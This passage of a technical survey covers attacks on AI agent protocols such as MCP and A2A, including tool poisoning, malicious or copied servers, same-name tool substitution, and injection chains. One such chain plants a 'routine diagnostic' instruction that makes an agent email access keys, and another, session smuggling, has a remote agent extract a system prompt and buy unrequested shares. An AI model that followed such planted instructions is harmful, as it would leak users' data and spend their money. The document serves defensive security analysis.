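The agent has permission for every step, and the data goes to an approved server. Microsoft reports that attackers used these techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but it names no victim and presents the case as a general pattern, so the report is better evidence that the attack is practical than that it is common.

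Under the protocol, a server should send a notification when its list of tools changes, though since July it sends these only to clients that opt in to that type. A hostile operator can withhold the notification, so the host has to fetch the list and compare it with the old one. The list may also legitimately vary with the caller's permissions, so a reviewer with a test account might see different tools from the clerk. A dishonest operator could use the same mechanism to show reviewers a clean description.

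### Code on the user's machine

A local server is a program that the host starts, normally with the host's own permissions. The two usually exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). If the software vendor supplied its email tool as a program for the clerk's laptop, a hostile version could read the clerk's files and send them away without involving the model. The MCP project's security policy accepts this, stating that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that stdio is not a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), so whoever deploys the server has to provide one.

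A remote server doesn't start with access to the user's machine, but its operator can exploit bugs in the software that connects to it. 8kSec gives the example of CVE-2025-6514, a flaw that the security company JFrog disclosed in mcp-remote, a widely used connector between MCP clients and remote servers. A hostile server could send a login address that made mcp-remote run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The attack didn't depend on deceiving a model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The Model Context Protocol's security guide now tells clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for logins and never to open them through a command shell.

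### Three attackers who use the same server

Threat models often group together attackers who have little in common. Huang and colleagues assume an adversary who "deploys or compromises" a server. The developer in Microsoft's example could be a fraudster, a disgruntled employee or an intruder with a stolen account. These attackers start with different knowledge, and the company would need to respond to each differently.

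The first attacker runs a server that is hostile from the start. A fraudster lists an email tool in the registry, and the furniture maker picks it. The fraudster knows nothing about the company at first but learns from every call and can behave well for months while waiting for a large invoice. Once the company discovers the fraud, it has to remove the server, revoke the mailbox token and treat everything the server returned as suspect.

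In a takeover, an intruder breaks into an honest vendor's systems. The intruder inherits the company's approval, the mailbox token and perhaps the stored mail of every other customer. If the payments firm is the victim, the intruder can make its server report that €4,000 went to the timber merchant when it went elsewhere. The intruder may not have long, because the vendor's staff could notice. Results from before the break-in are probably sound, and the company can resume using the server once the vendor regains control.

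An honest server can also relay hostile content. A stranger emails the accounts mailbox, and the vendor's server passes the message on as it should. The stranger is the kind of attacker studied in indirect prompt injection research, who cannot rewrite a tool description, see the arguments of a call or hide other emails. Willison points out that the honest WhatsApp server in the demonstration could be dangerous by itself, since anyone can send its user a message with instructions for the model. Switching to another email vendor wouldn't protect the furniture maker, because any honest server would return the same message.

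### How hostile servers reach users

An attacker can attract users without a break-in by publishing a server under a familiar name. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. The package was on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, where it had about 1,500 downloads a week. A developer, not Postmark, had published it, copying the code of Postmark's own MCP server and using the same name.

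The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the outside address. The line was in the program, not the tool description, so the attack did not involve tool poisoning. The model wrote the right email to the right person, and an approval dialog would have shown just that, because the program added the extra recipient afterwards. AgentDojo and InjecAgent could not have represented this attack because they assume that the tools are trustworthy.

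It is not clear whether the developer planned the theft from the beginning. Either way, a user would have seen a long run of good behaviour followed by an update.

Attackers can also distribute malicious servers through registries. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried had accepted a malicious test entry. A registry listing is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked the server. Huang and colleagues cite a count of more than 18,000 servers on one marketplace, too many to review by hand. They also cite a study by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source servers, 5.5% of which showed signs of tool poisoning. Suspicious text in a description doesn't prove bad intent, so the share of deliberately hostile servers may be lower.

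Some hosts let users install a local server with one click. The Model Context Protocol's security guide requires these hosts to show the full command that will run, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. This would expose a command that deletes files, but it would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the command to install a malicious package looks the same as the command to install a safe one.

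### Whether a connected server counts as trusted

Under the overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, developers should treat descriptions of tool behaviour, such as annotations, as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". The overview doesn't explain how a server becomes trusted. Invariant Labs, however, wrote in 2025 that MCP's security model assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy.

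The more detailed chapter on tools makes this a firm requirement, but only for annotations. A host can easily comply by ignoring a read-only label and asking the user anyway. It can't ignore the description, because the model needs it. A host that treats the description as untrusted therefore has few options besides filtering it, limiting what the model can do afterwards, or refusing to connect.

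The project's developers raised a similar problem when they designed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. In the March post, the maintainers say that actual guarantees should come from network controls and sandboxes. They also concede that most clients treat all installed servers as equally trusted.

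Invariant Labs was therefore wrong about the written rule but right about what most hosts do, which matters more for a threat model. If a company lists "trusted servers" among its assumptions when it knows only that someone installed them, its threat model leaves out the attacker.

Willison argues that the underlying weakness appears whenever a model has tools and reads untrusted text, whether or not it uses MCP. The maintainers largely agree, but add that MCP makes risky combinations easier to assemble because users routinely connect several servers at once. Microsoft's answer is to treat each server as part of the company's software supply chain, with a named owner, and to review changes to a tool description as strictly as changes to the agent's system prompt.

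### The dispute over local commands

OX Security's April 2026 report started a separate dispute about how hosts launch local servers. A host keeps a configuration entry for each server, containing the command that starts it. OX found that MCP's official development kits run whatever command the entry contains, even one that doesn't start a tool server, so anyone who can change the entry can run any command on the machine. According to Tom's Hardware, user-controlled input can reach the command without sanitization.

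OX ran commands on six production platforms and listed ten vulnerabilities in named products. Several of the products let an outsider enter the command through a web interface, in some cases without logging in. In Windsurf, a coding tool, planted text could cause a command to run without the user clicking on anything.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. According to OX, Anthropic considers the launch method a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitizing what they pass to it. OX wanted changes in the shared development kits, which would protect every product built on them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the four fixes OX proposed.

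- Launch servers only from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what will run, and not from arbitrary commands.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include variable arguments.
- Have marketplaces require manifests signed by developers whose identity someone has verified.

Much of OX's evidence concerns an outsider who can write to a host's configuration, rather than a hostile tool server. When the server is hostile, Anthropic and the maintainers have the stronger case, because a user who installs a malicious program has already let it run, and launching it differently wouldn't make it safe. Blocking high-risk programs might also achieve less than OX hopes. OX's own list includes Upsonic, which permits only certain commands, but an attacker could get around that restriction by passing arguments to npm and npx, the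 standard programs for installing and running JavaScript packages.

OX has the better argument about careless developers. So many products pass outside input to the same function that telling developers to be careful has evidently not worked, and an explicit "dangerous mode" would add little work for honest developers. OX's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are less persuasive. The number of downloads doesn't measure how many installations are exposed, and an outsider has no direct way into a desktop application whose configuration only its owner can edit.

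### Pinning and signing tool definitions

Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits both recommend that hosts check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. To pin a tool definition, the host hashes its name, description and input schema at approval, producing a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. The host recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the definition, and asks the user to approve the tool again if the hash has changed. This would have kept the poisoned descriptions in the WhatsApp demonstration and Microsoft's example from taking effect unnoticed.

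Pinning one part of a tool server can leave other parts free to change. Many companies already fix the version of each software package they install, but Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that a server can send a new description without a package update. Pinning a server's certificate, which Trail of Bits describes, detects an impostor answering in the server's place but not a new description from the same server. Pinning a tool's definition doesn't prevent changes to its code. The blind copy in postmark-mcp needed no change to the description, so only a pinned package version would have kept users on the harmless release.

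Signing adds evidence of who wrote a definition. The publisher signs it with a private key, and the host checks the signature against the publisher's public key. Huang and colleagues cite a proposal by Bhatt and colleagues to build stronger tool definitions on OAuth to prevent impersonation and changes after approval. A signature from Postmark would have distinguished its server from the copy on npm if users' hosts had checked for one. But an intruder who takes over a vendor's systems may also get the signing key, and can then sign a poisoned description that passes the check.

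| Attack | Pinned definition detects it? | Pinned package version stops it? | Signed definition detects it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server changes its description | Yes | No | Only if the attacker lacks the key |
| Package update adds hostile code, same description | No | Yes, until someone installs the update | No |
| Stranger publishes a copy under a known name | No | No | Yes, if the host knows whose key to expect |
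| Server was hostile when the user approved it | No | No | No |
| Server returns false results | No | No | No |
| Honest server relays a hostile email | No | No | No |

Pinning can also lead to careless approvals. A hash shows that a description changed but not whether the change is harmful, and honest vendors change their descriptions often. If every corrected typo brings up another approval dialog, the clerk will soon approve them all without reading. Huang and colleagues list this approval fatigue among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. A company could reduce the problem by sending changes to an administrator who sees the old and new text side by side.

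MCP doesn't yet have an agreed rule for changes made after approval. According to Model Context Protocol, the scope of the project's Security Interest Group includes whether to treat such a change as a versioning matter, a reason for fresh approval or a security event. It also includes how clients should verify a server's identity.

Pinning and signatures don't protect the company from a server that was already hostile when approved, because the pinned description is already poisoned and the signature is the fraudster's own. The company then has to limit what the server can reach and check its output against another source. A sandbox can keep a local server away from the clerk's other files, and a narrow token can let the email server read the accounts mailbox but not send from it. Neither measure would reveal a changed account number on the timber merchant's invoice. The clerk could catch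 that by phoning the merchant, as long as the number didn't come from the mailbox.

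## Attacks that depend on several servers or protocols

A hostile email server has no token for a payments server, so it can't make payments itself. But the output of both servers enters one context, and the model that reads it can call the payment tool. The email server's operator only has to write text that gets the model to call it. The model then acts as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. A narrower token for the email server wouldn't help, because the payment is made with the payments server's token.

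The number of possible attack routes between servers grows faster than the number of servers. If a host connects to n servers, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which text from one could influence calls to the other, so two servers give 2 pairs and ten give 90. A company that reviews each new server separately won't examine any of these pairs.

A hostile server can also take over calls meant for an honest one by offering a tool with the same name.

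### Two payment tools with one name

MCP doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers, and it doesn't tie a name to a verified provider. In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when two servers offer payment tools with the same name. In their scenario, a financial institution's assistant authorizes payments to merchants, and the user asks for the official, bank-approved tool. One server belongs to the approved payment provider. The other belongs to an attacker, and its tool returns a convincing "approved" message and leaves a marker that shows the researchers which tool ran.

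The attacker can run a server and get it listed where the host finds legitimate ones, or add their own tool to a previously legitimate server. The attacker can't break into the host, break encryption or intercept network traffic. A trial counts as a violation if the attacker's tool runs while the legitimate server is available.

The client used one of three policies to select a tool. It took the first tool with the right name, took the one whose metadata (name, description and similar fields) best matched the request, or chose at random when two tools scored the same. Each condition had 100 trials.

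| Selection policy | Condition | Violations in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First match, fixed configuration | Legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First match, fixed configuration | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
| First match, registry folder | File names put the legitimate server first | 0 |
| First match, registry folder | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 |
| Best match | Legitimate tool's metadata has "trust cues" | 0 |
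| Best match | Attacker's metadata has "trust cues" | 100 |
| Random choice between equal scores | Attacker copies the legitimate metadata | 52 |

In the first-match attack, the client reads down a list and stops at the first matching name, so an attacker can get their entry chosen by using a file name that sorts early. The attack doesn't deceive a model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection against it.

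The 100 trials add less evidence than they seem to. Six of the seven conditions are deterministic, so one trial of each would have given the same result, and the seventh condition's result of 52 is about what 100 coin tosses would produce. The testbed is also minimal, with one small client, two servers and one payment task repeated under selection rules that the researchers wrote. The experiment shows that a client can follow MCP and still run the wrong provider's tool, but it doesn't measure how often commercial hosts do so.

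*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that Cursor, a commercial host, ran whichever of two same-named tools came first in its list, even when the model had picked the other one. Cursor prefixed each tool's name with its server's name to tell the tools apart, but ignored the prefix when it made the call. The list followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file, so a hostile server could receive calls meant for an honest one only if the file listed the hostile server first.

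### When a language model chooses the tool

The February experiment used simple rules to select a tool. In November, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (*When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, 2026) let five language models choose between a legitimate tool for fetching datasets and an attacker's tool. They varied the name, description and input schema of the attacker's tool across twelve conditions. In each condition, every model received ten wordings of the request, five times each. Four of the twelve conditions show the pattern, measured as the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

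| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, incompatible schema | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, compatible schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Unrelated name, description that claims approval, compatible schema | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

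A matching name alone had almost no effect. The attack worked best when the attacker's tool also had the right description and accepted the arguments the task required. A rule against duplicate names would not be enough, because three of the models chose a tool with an unrelated name in at least a fifth of trials when its description claimed official approval.

The 100% figures are odd, because a model choosing at random between two tools that look alike would pick the attacker's about half the time. Something else in the setup probably influenced the three models that always picked it. It may have been the order in which the tools were listed, which Anbiaee and colleagues don't report varying. If so, reversing the order could lower the figures sharply.

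Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user what to do in the other 94% of those trials. Asking is much safer than guessing, but the user has to know which server is right, and a question that shows two identical names won't help them decide.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that hosts identify a tool by the server that registered it as well as by its name. A third-party tool called "read_file" could then never replace the host's own. The host has to enforce this in code, as Cursor's ignored prefixes show. If the model makes the choice, an attacker can also try to persuade it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes attackers who copy a tool's name and add a description saying that the original is deprecated. The furniture maker could configure its host to send payments only to the payments firm's server, whatever the model asks for. That would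 prevent substitution, but a hostile email server could still influence the payments.

### One server's text and another server's tools

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term cross-server tool shadowing for attacks in which one server influences how the model uses another server's tools. A hostile server might use its description or results to instruct the model to add a hidden recipient whenever it sends an email with another server's tool. The hostile server never calls the email tool itself, so the email vendor sees only an ordinary request from its customer. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration worked this way.

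The result resembles the postmark-mcp theft, but the user is more likely to notice it. In tool shadowing, the model itself writes the extra address into the call, so an approval window that displays every argument would show it.

A chain of tools can also do harm when every server is honest. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can plant text where some tool will fetch it and who has an address for receiving stolen data. The attacker can't compromise the host, the model or any server, and has no access to the traffic between them. Research on indirect prompt injection assumes the same attacker. Connecting more servers gives the attacker more tools to misuse through the planted text, even though the attacker's own access stays the same.

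In one example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to run a "routine diagnostic", which consists of reading the file that lists the user's tool servers and emailing its contents, including access keys, to the attacker. The model calls the social media, file and email servers in turn, and each server works normally.

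Such a chain needs a tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers to see how common these are. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked the results, which left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had Cursor run these to see what they did. They confirmed that 1,062 tools on 370 servers could do at least one of the three jobs.

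- 487 could bring in outside text.
- 406 could read private data.
- 190 could send data out.

Two tools could do all three, including one that runs any command on the user's machine.

Most of the tools that Zhao and colleagues call exploitable have no defect. An email tool, for example, counts as exploitable because it can send email. The 8.7% share therefore measures how common such functions are. It may be too low, since about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that the researchers had trouble getting.

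The researchers also built ten complete chains and ran each ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution switched on. The user asked only to fetch a web page, which contained the attacker's instructions. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable chain succeeded eight times. The one that never worked combined web scraping, work plans and the naming of music collections, and the researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to link them naturally. Chains of tools that people would plausibly use together, such as email and files, are therefore more dangerous.

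In a further test of one chain across five hosts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while most attempts succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models are now old, so the results are little evidence about current ones. Switching off approval also helped the attacker, but many users do the same. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones approve everything automatically. Their assumption that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's setup is less clearly justified, because they knew which tools they had connected when they wrote the malicious pages.

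*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes a tool server with clean code and a clean description, then plants instructions on a website that the server reads. Pinning and signing the tool definition would not reveal this attack, because the planted instructions are not in the definition.

MCP's rule that servers must sanitize their output offers little protection in practice, even when the server is honest. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the MCP project's own server for fetching web pages, and it relayed all five planted instructions unchanged.

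### From a credit report to a payment

The same thing can happen across two protocols. In the invoice example, a reply that arrives over A2A could redirect a payment made over MCP.

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the timber merchant's €4,000 deposit if its credit is good. The host sends the merchant's name and registration number to the credit bureau's agent over A2A.
2. The agent, or a subcontractor it uses, returns a favourable report. One line says that the merchant has changed banks and gives a new account number.
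3. The host adds the report to the context, where the invoice already is.
4. The model prefers the newer account number and writes a payment call. The host sends it over MCP with a valid token.
5. The clerk sees the right merchant and the right amount, approves the call, and the money goes to the thief.

Every message follows the rules of its protocol. The payments firm receives an account number but isn't told that it came from a credit report, and the credit bureau never sees the payment. A security review of either link would find nothing wrong, because the mistake happens inside the host.

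A design like CaMeL could stop this. If the plan takes the account number from the invoice and only a credit rating from the report, the line about a new bank cannot change which account is paid. The attacker would have to tamper with the invoice instead.

Zheng and colleagues studied combinations of protocols with a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a simplified system for one that breaks a stated rule. They paired five agent protocols in eight ways and wrote 43 security requirements for the pairs, for example that planted text must not lead to an action needing special permission. The checker found violations of 30 requirements, including 7 of the 9 for MCP with A2A. In one of those 7, planted text in an MCP tool's output causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than anyone granted it, which is the opposite direction to the invoice example.

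These violations show that nothing in the protocols' written rules would block the attack once the model had followed the injected instructions. The numbers don't measure how likely an attack is, because the checker lets the attacker inject instructions, whereas a real model may ignore them. The requirements also come from the researchers' own framework, so a violation often means that the protocols never promised the protection.

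### Downgrade and relay at protocol bridges

A bridge is software that translates between protocols or passes requests from one to another. *InterSAGE* (2026) mentions one example, IBM's ContextForge, a gateway that handles both MCP and A2A.

In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets an exchange to use weaker rules than it otherwise would. Suppose the furniture maker's host asks the clerk to approve every MCP payment, and the payments firm also offers an A2A agent that settles invoices. Planted text could get the model to delegate the payment to that agent. A2A doesn't require user consent, so unless the host asks for approval there too, the clerk never sees the payment. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) found the same kind of bypass in a formal model that joined a tool protocol to one without consent checks. It also found that 20 of 21 requirements for combined protocols failed.

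In a relay attack, a message gains authority by passing through a trusted go-between. For example, a bridge might accept a request from a little-known A2A agent and forward it to a payment server as an MCP call under the bridge's own token. The server would receive a request from a trusted client, with no sign of which agent started it.

Anbiaee and colleagues warn of both attacks, reasoning that the protocols make different assumptions about trust and check identity differently, but they tested neither. The evidence for attacks on combined protocols varies widely.

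| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planted text or misplaced trust spreads along chained MCP servers | Four tests on MCP software by Zheng and colleagues, each confirming a failure |
| Text from an MCP tool triggers an action over the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents | One test by Zheng and colleagues, which confirmed the injection |
| Planted text in MCP output expands an A2A agent's authority | Formal model only |
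| A request avoids a consent check by taking another protocol | Formal model only |
| A bridge between MCP and A2A relays a request under its own authority | Argument by Anbiaee and colleagues, without a test |

As a remedy, Anbiaee and colleagues propose that bridges carry over a sender's identity, its capabilities and the origin of its data, and tie each message to the protocol it was written for. A bridge can preserve identity by attaching a signed record of who sent a request, but the origin of data is harder to preserve when a language model processes the data along the way. If the model reads an invoice and a credit report and then writes a payment call, the call doesn't show which document the account number came from. The host has to track that separately, as CaMeL does.

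## The malicious remote agent

A host sends a tool server a call with set arguments and gets back a result, but it sends a remote agent a goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it, which other agents to involve and what else it needs to know. Tool servers and remote agents can both hide how they work, but A2A makes long exchanges with someone else's model routine.

| | Tool server over MCP | Remote agent over A2A |
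|---|---|---|
| What the host sends | A call with arguments | A task, often with background information |
| Who plans the work | Mostly the host's model | The remote agent |
| Usual exchange | One call, one result | A conversation that the agent can pause to ask for more |
| Further parties | Services behind the server | Other agents, which may delegate again |

In the invoice example, the email server needs a field in its input schema to request extra data. But the credit bureau's agent can ask how much the company plans to pay, then base its next question on the answer.

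A malicious remote agent can use many of the same attacks as a malicious tool server. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, notes that an operator can put instructions in an agent card (as in a tool description), imitate a trusted agent, or turn hostile after a client has accepted the agent. The company also claims that MCP rules out attacks that adapt over a conversation, because tool servers generally keep no history and don't run AI models. This claim is too strong, because a server's operator can keep a history and run a model without disclosing either.

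### How A2ABreak searches for flaws

Lotfi and colleagues searched in five steps for attacks that their compliant adversary could carry out. This adversary follows every A2A rule, and all optional safeguards, such as card signing, are switched on.

1. Claude models extracted 929 statements from version 1.0.0 of the specification, in one pass for definitions and another for rules. They then checked each statement against the original text.
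2. The 283 statements that described changes of state went into a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. For example, a task moves from "working" to "input required" when the agent asks a question. After the removal of duplicates, the machine had 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. A model searched the machine for gaps, such as a sensitive step with no authorization check. Five runs produced 17 different candidate flaws.
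4. The system then tried to refute each candidate by retracing the attack and looking for a rule that would block it. It rejected one and kept 16.
5. Three of the researchers reviewed the 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules would prevent the attack.

Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were real, a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines precision P with recall R, the share of real flaws that a system finds:

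F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6% imply 100% recall, which means that step 4 didn't discard any flaw the reviewers would have confirmed. But the recall calculation leaves out flaws that step 3 never proposed, so the F1 score is almost no help in estimating how many flaws A2ABreak missed.

In a separate test on 14 protocols with known state machines, A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even with lenient matching of names. If its map of A2A has similar gaps, it could have missed flaws in the protocol.

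For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a state machine. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks. This suggests that the state machine helps, though two runs are a small sample. A full run of A2ABreak cost about $41 in model fees, so A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat it for every revision.

### Eleven gaps in the rules

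| Stage | Flaw | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills on an agent card | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Discovery | The rules leave a gap in which signing keys to trust | Secrecy |
| Initiation | One client can enter another's conversation | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Task execution | Live updates can continue after a client loses access | Secrecy |
| Task execution | Output sent in pieces lacks an integrity check | Accuracy |
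| Task execution | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Task execution | Nobody verifies the address that receives notifications | Secrecy, availability |
| Interruption | A login request in mid-task can lead to wider permissions | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Interruption | The original user's identity gets lost along a delegation chain | Secrecy |
| Interruption | Agents that delegate in a circle can wait for each other forever | Availability |
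| Interruption | A paused task has no time limit | Availability |

Most of these threats don't require anyone to trick a language model. Two agents could wait for each other forever even if both resisted every prompt injection. In some of the threats, the attacker is a client or an intermediary, not the remote agent.

Lotfi and colleagues checked three of the flaws with formal models: the unverified skills, the open conversations and the lost identities. In each model, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections but failed once the proposed fix was added. The researchers left attacks on running agents to future work. Their findings therefore identify gaps in a specification, some of which a particular product may already have closed.

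### Skills that nobody verifies

Suppose the furniture maker's host doesn't have a fixed credit bureau and chooses one from the agent cards it finds.

1. A fraudster publishes a card for an agent that offers credit checks on European companies, and signs it.
2. The host verifies the signature and picks the agent for its advertised skills.
3. The host logs in and sends the timber merchant's details. The agent asks for the company's payment history with other suppliers, supposedly for comparison, and the host sends that too.
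4. The agent keeps the data and invents a favourable report.
5. The task ends as "completed", and the host's model uses the report to justify the payment.

The signature is genuine, but it proves only that the fraudster published the card. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a proof of concept for this kind of attack, in which a host's model chose agents by their cards. A rogue agent chosen for the task can capture the data or return false results. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) covers a direct attack on the host, in which the card contains instructions that the host's model may follow. This is the A2A version of tool poisoning, and it can work before the host has delegated anything.

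In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers rated 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, told readers to make Einstein their top recommendation, which is closer to pushy advertising than to theft. The reviewers judged only the text and would have rated a sober, plausible lie as benign, so the survey can't show how many advertised skills are false.

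Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a card checker that combines fixed rules with a language model as judge. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best judge caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the untouched cards. Results on the 310 real cards were weaker. GPT-5.5 agreed most with the reviewers, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but flagging 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign cards. A checker like this can find planted instructions and exaggerated claims, but it cannot determine whether an agent has the abilities its card lists, such as checking credit.

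Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party attestation as the fix. An outside body would sign a statement linking a skill to a particular agent and key for a limited period, and clients would have to verify the statement before delegating a sensitive task. Clients would get the outside body's key from their own settings, because a fraudster could put a link to a fake key in the card. The researchers acknowledge that attestation wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves once it has the task.

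Attestation also needs an agreed meaning for each skill. Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't supply one, since a skill is only a name, tags and examples. A financial regulator might be able to define a credit check, but it is harder to imagine who would certify "summarizes documents". No message format can make an agent honest or competent, so calling unverified skills a vulnerability in A2A is somewhat exaggerated. A standard place to attach outside evidence would still be useful.

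### What ANP's verified identities prove

If the furniture maker already knows its credit bureau's decentralized identifier on ANP, a fraudster can't pose as the bureau without stealing its cryptographic key. The furniture maker can also recognize an agent it used last month and refuse to deal with one that cheated it.

None of this shows whether the agent is honest or good at its job. A fraudster can create an identifier and prove control of it. An honest agent with a valid identifier may be bad at credit checks, and an intruder who takes over the real bureau may be able to use its key. Ghumare likewise advises developers to verify the signature on an A2A card and then decide separately whether to trust the organization behind it.

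Checking an agent's identity at the start also doesn't stop it from behaving maliciously later. *AEP* (2026), which proposes another agent protocol, tests against agents that act like ordinary collaborators during discovery, then return poisoned content with no openly malicious instructions once another agent contacts them. A verified identity would help the victim afterwards if it led to a company they could sue, but much less if the owner could abandon that identity and create another.

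### Entering another client's conversation

A remote agent may serve many clients, and it uses context identifiers to keep their conversations separate. Microsoft (2026) describes a context identifier as a string that groups the related tasks in one conversation. The remote agent normally creates the identifier on first contact, and the client sends it back with each later message.

A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but has no such rule for contexts. In the invoice example, a competitor that uses the same honest credit bureau as the furniture maker could exploit this.

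1. The furniture maker's host asks the bureau's agent about the timber merchant and mentions the €4,000 deposit. The agent stores the exchange under a context identifier.
2. The competitor logs in with its own valid credentials. It sends a message containing the furniture maker's context identifier and no task identifier, which A2A allows as a way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
3. The agent checks the login and whether the identifiers are consistent. No rule makes it check who owns the conversation, so it opens the task.
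4. The competitor asks which suppliers have come up recently, and the agent answers from the furniture maker's history.
5. The competitor adds a false statement that the merchant has missed several payments. The statement stays in the history and may affect the next report to the furniture maker.

Step 4 is an access control failure, and the agent reveals the data without any hidden instruction. Step 5 is more like indirect prompt injection, but the planted text is in the conversation history, which is a more credible source for the model than a stranger's web page.

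The attacker has to know the identifier, and Lotfi and colleagues don't explain how the attacker would get it. A long random identifier would be very hard to guess, but not all identifiers are random. In a post from the Agentic AI Foundation, one team says it builds the identifier from the names of the application, user and session, because A2A has no standard field for who is asking. This is reasonable because the team runs both ends of the connection, but on a service open to outside clients, the same design could make identifiers much easier to guess.

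The proposed fix ties each context to the authenticated client that created it and rejects messages from anyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share. This looks like a small change, since A2A already requires similar checks for tasks, and a developer could add it without waiting for a new specification.

Lotfi and colleagues consider this flaw and the loss of identity along delegation chains the two most severe, and they reported both to A2A's maintainers. They write that the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and that they are working with it to address both flaws in the specification. They don't say whether the committee accepted the proposed fixes.

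### Manipulation over many turns

In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A client agent sends an ordinary request to a malicious remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent uses the open session to send extra questions or instructions. It then returns the answer the client wanted, so the user sees a normal result.

The team built a financial assistant as the client and a research assistant as the malicious remote agent. In the first demonstration, the user asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant revealed its system instructions, its tools and their input schemas, and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. The client's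 log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would probably show none of them.

In the second demonstration, the attacker already knew the client's tools, perhaps from an attack like the first. The research assistant sent extra "requirements" along with the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The purchase relied on the client's own authority, so this was another confused deputy attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites a similar result by Kim and colleagues, in which an outside agent got a client's internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without violating either protocol.

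Unit 42 doesn't give a success rate, so its demonstrations show only that the attack can work. It says that it hasn't seen the attack in real use and that the technique isn't a vulnerability in A2A itself. Any protocol that supports long conversations between agents would have the same problem.

Unlike the sender of a malicious email, a malicious remote agent gets a reply to each message and can keep asking for more input. It can use this feedback to adjust its attack, so its attempts are closer to the adaptive searches of Nasr and colleagues than to AgentDojo's fixed texts, though the client's replies are less informative than a detector's confidence score.

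Palo Alto Networks recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification. This would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have been less effective against the leak, because the client revealed its data in conversation without taking any action that looked sensitive.

The company also suggests comparing each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts off topic. This could catch an agent that asks about a user's portfolio when the request was for market news. But an attack can stay on topic, for example when an agent running a credit check asks about the size of the planned payment or makes a false statement about the merchant's finances.

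### Instructions that spread between agents

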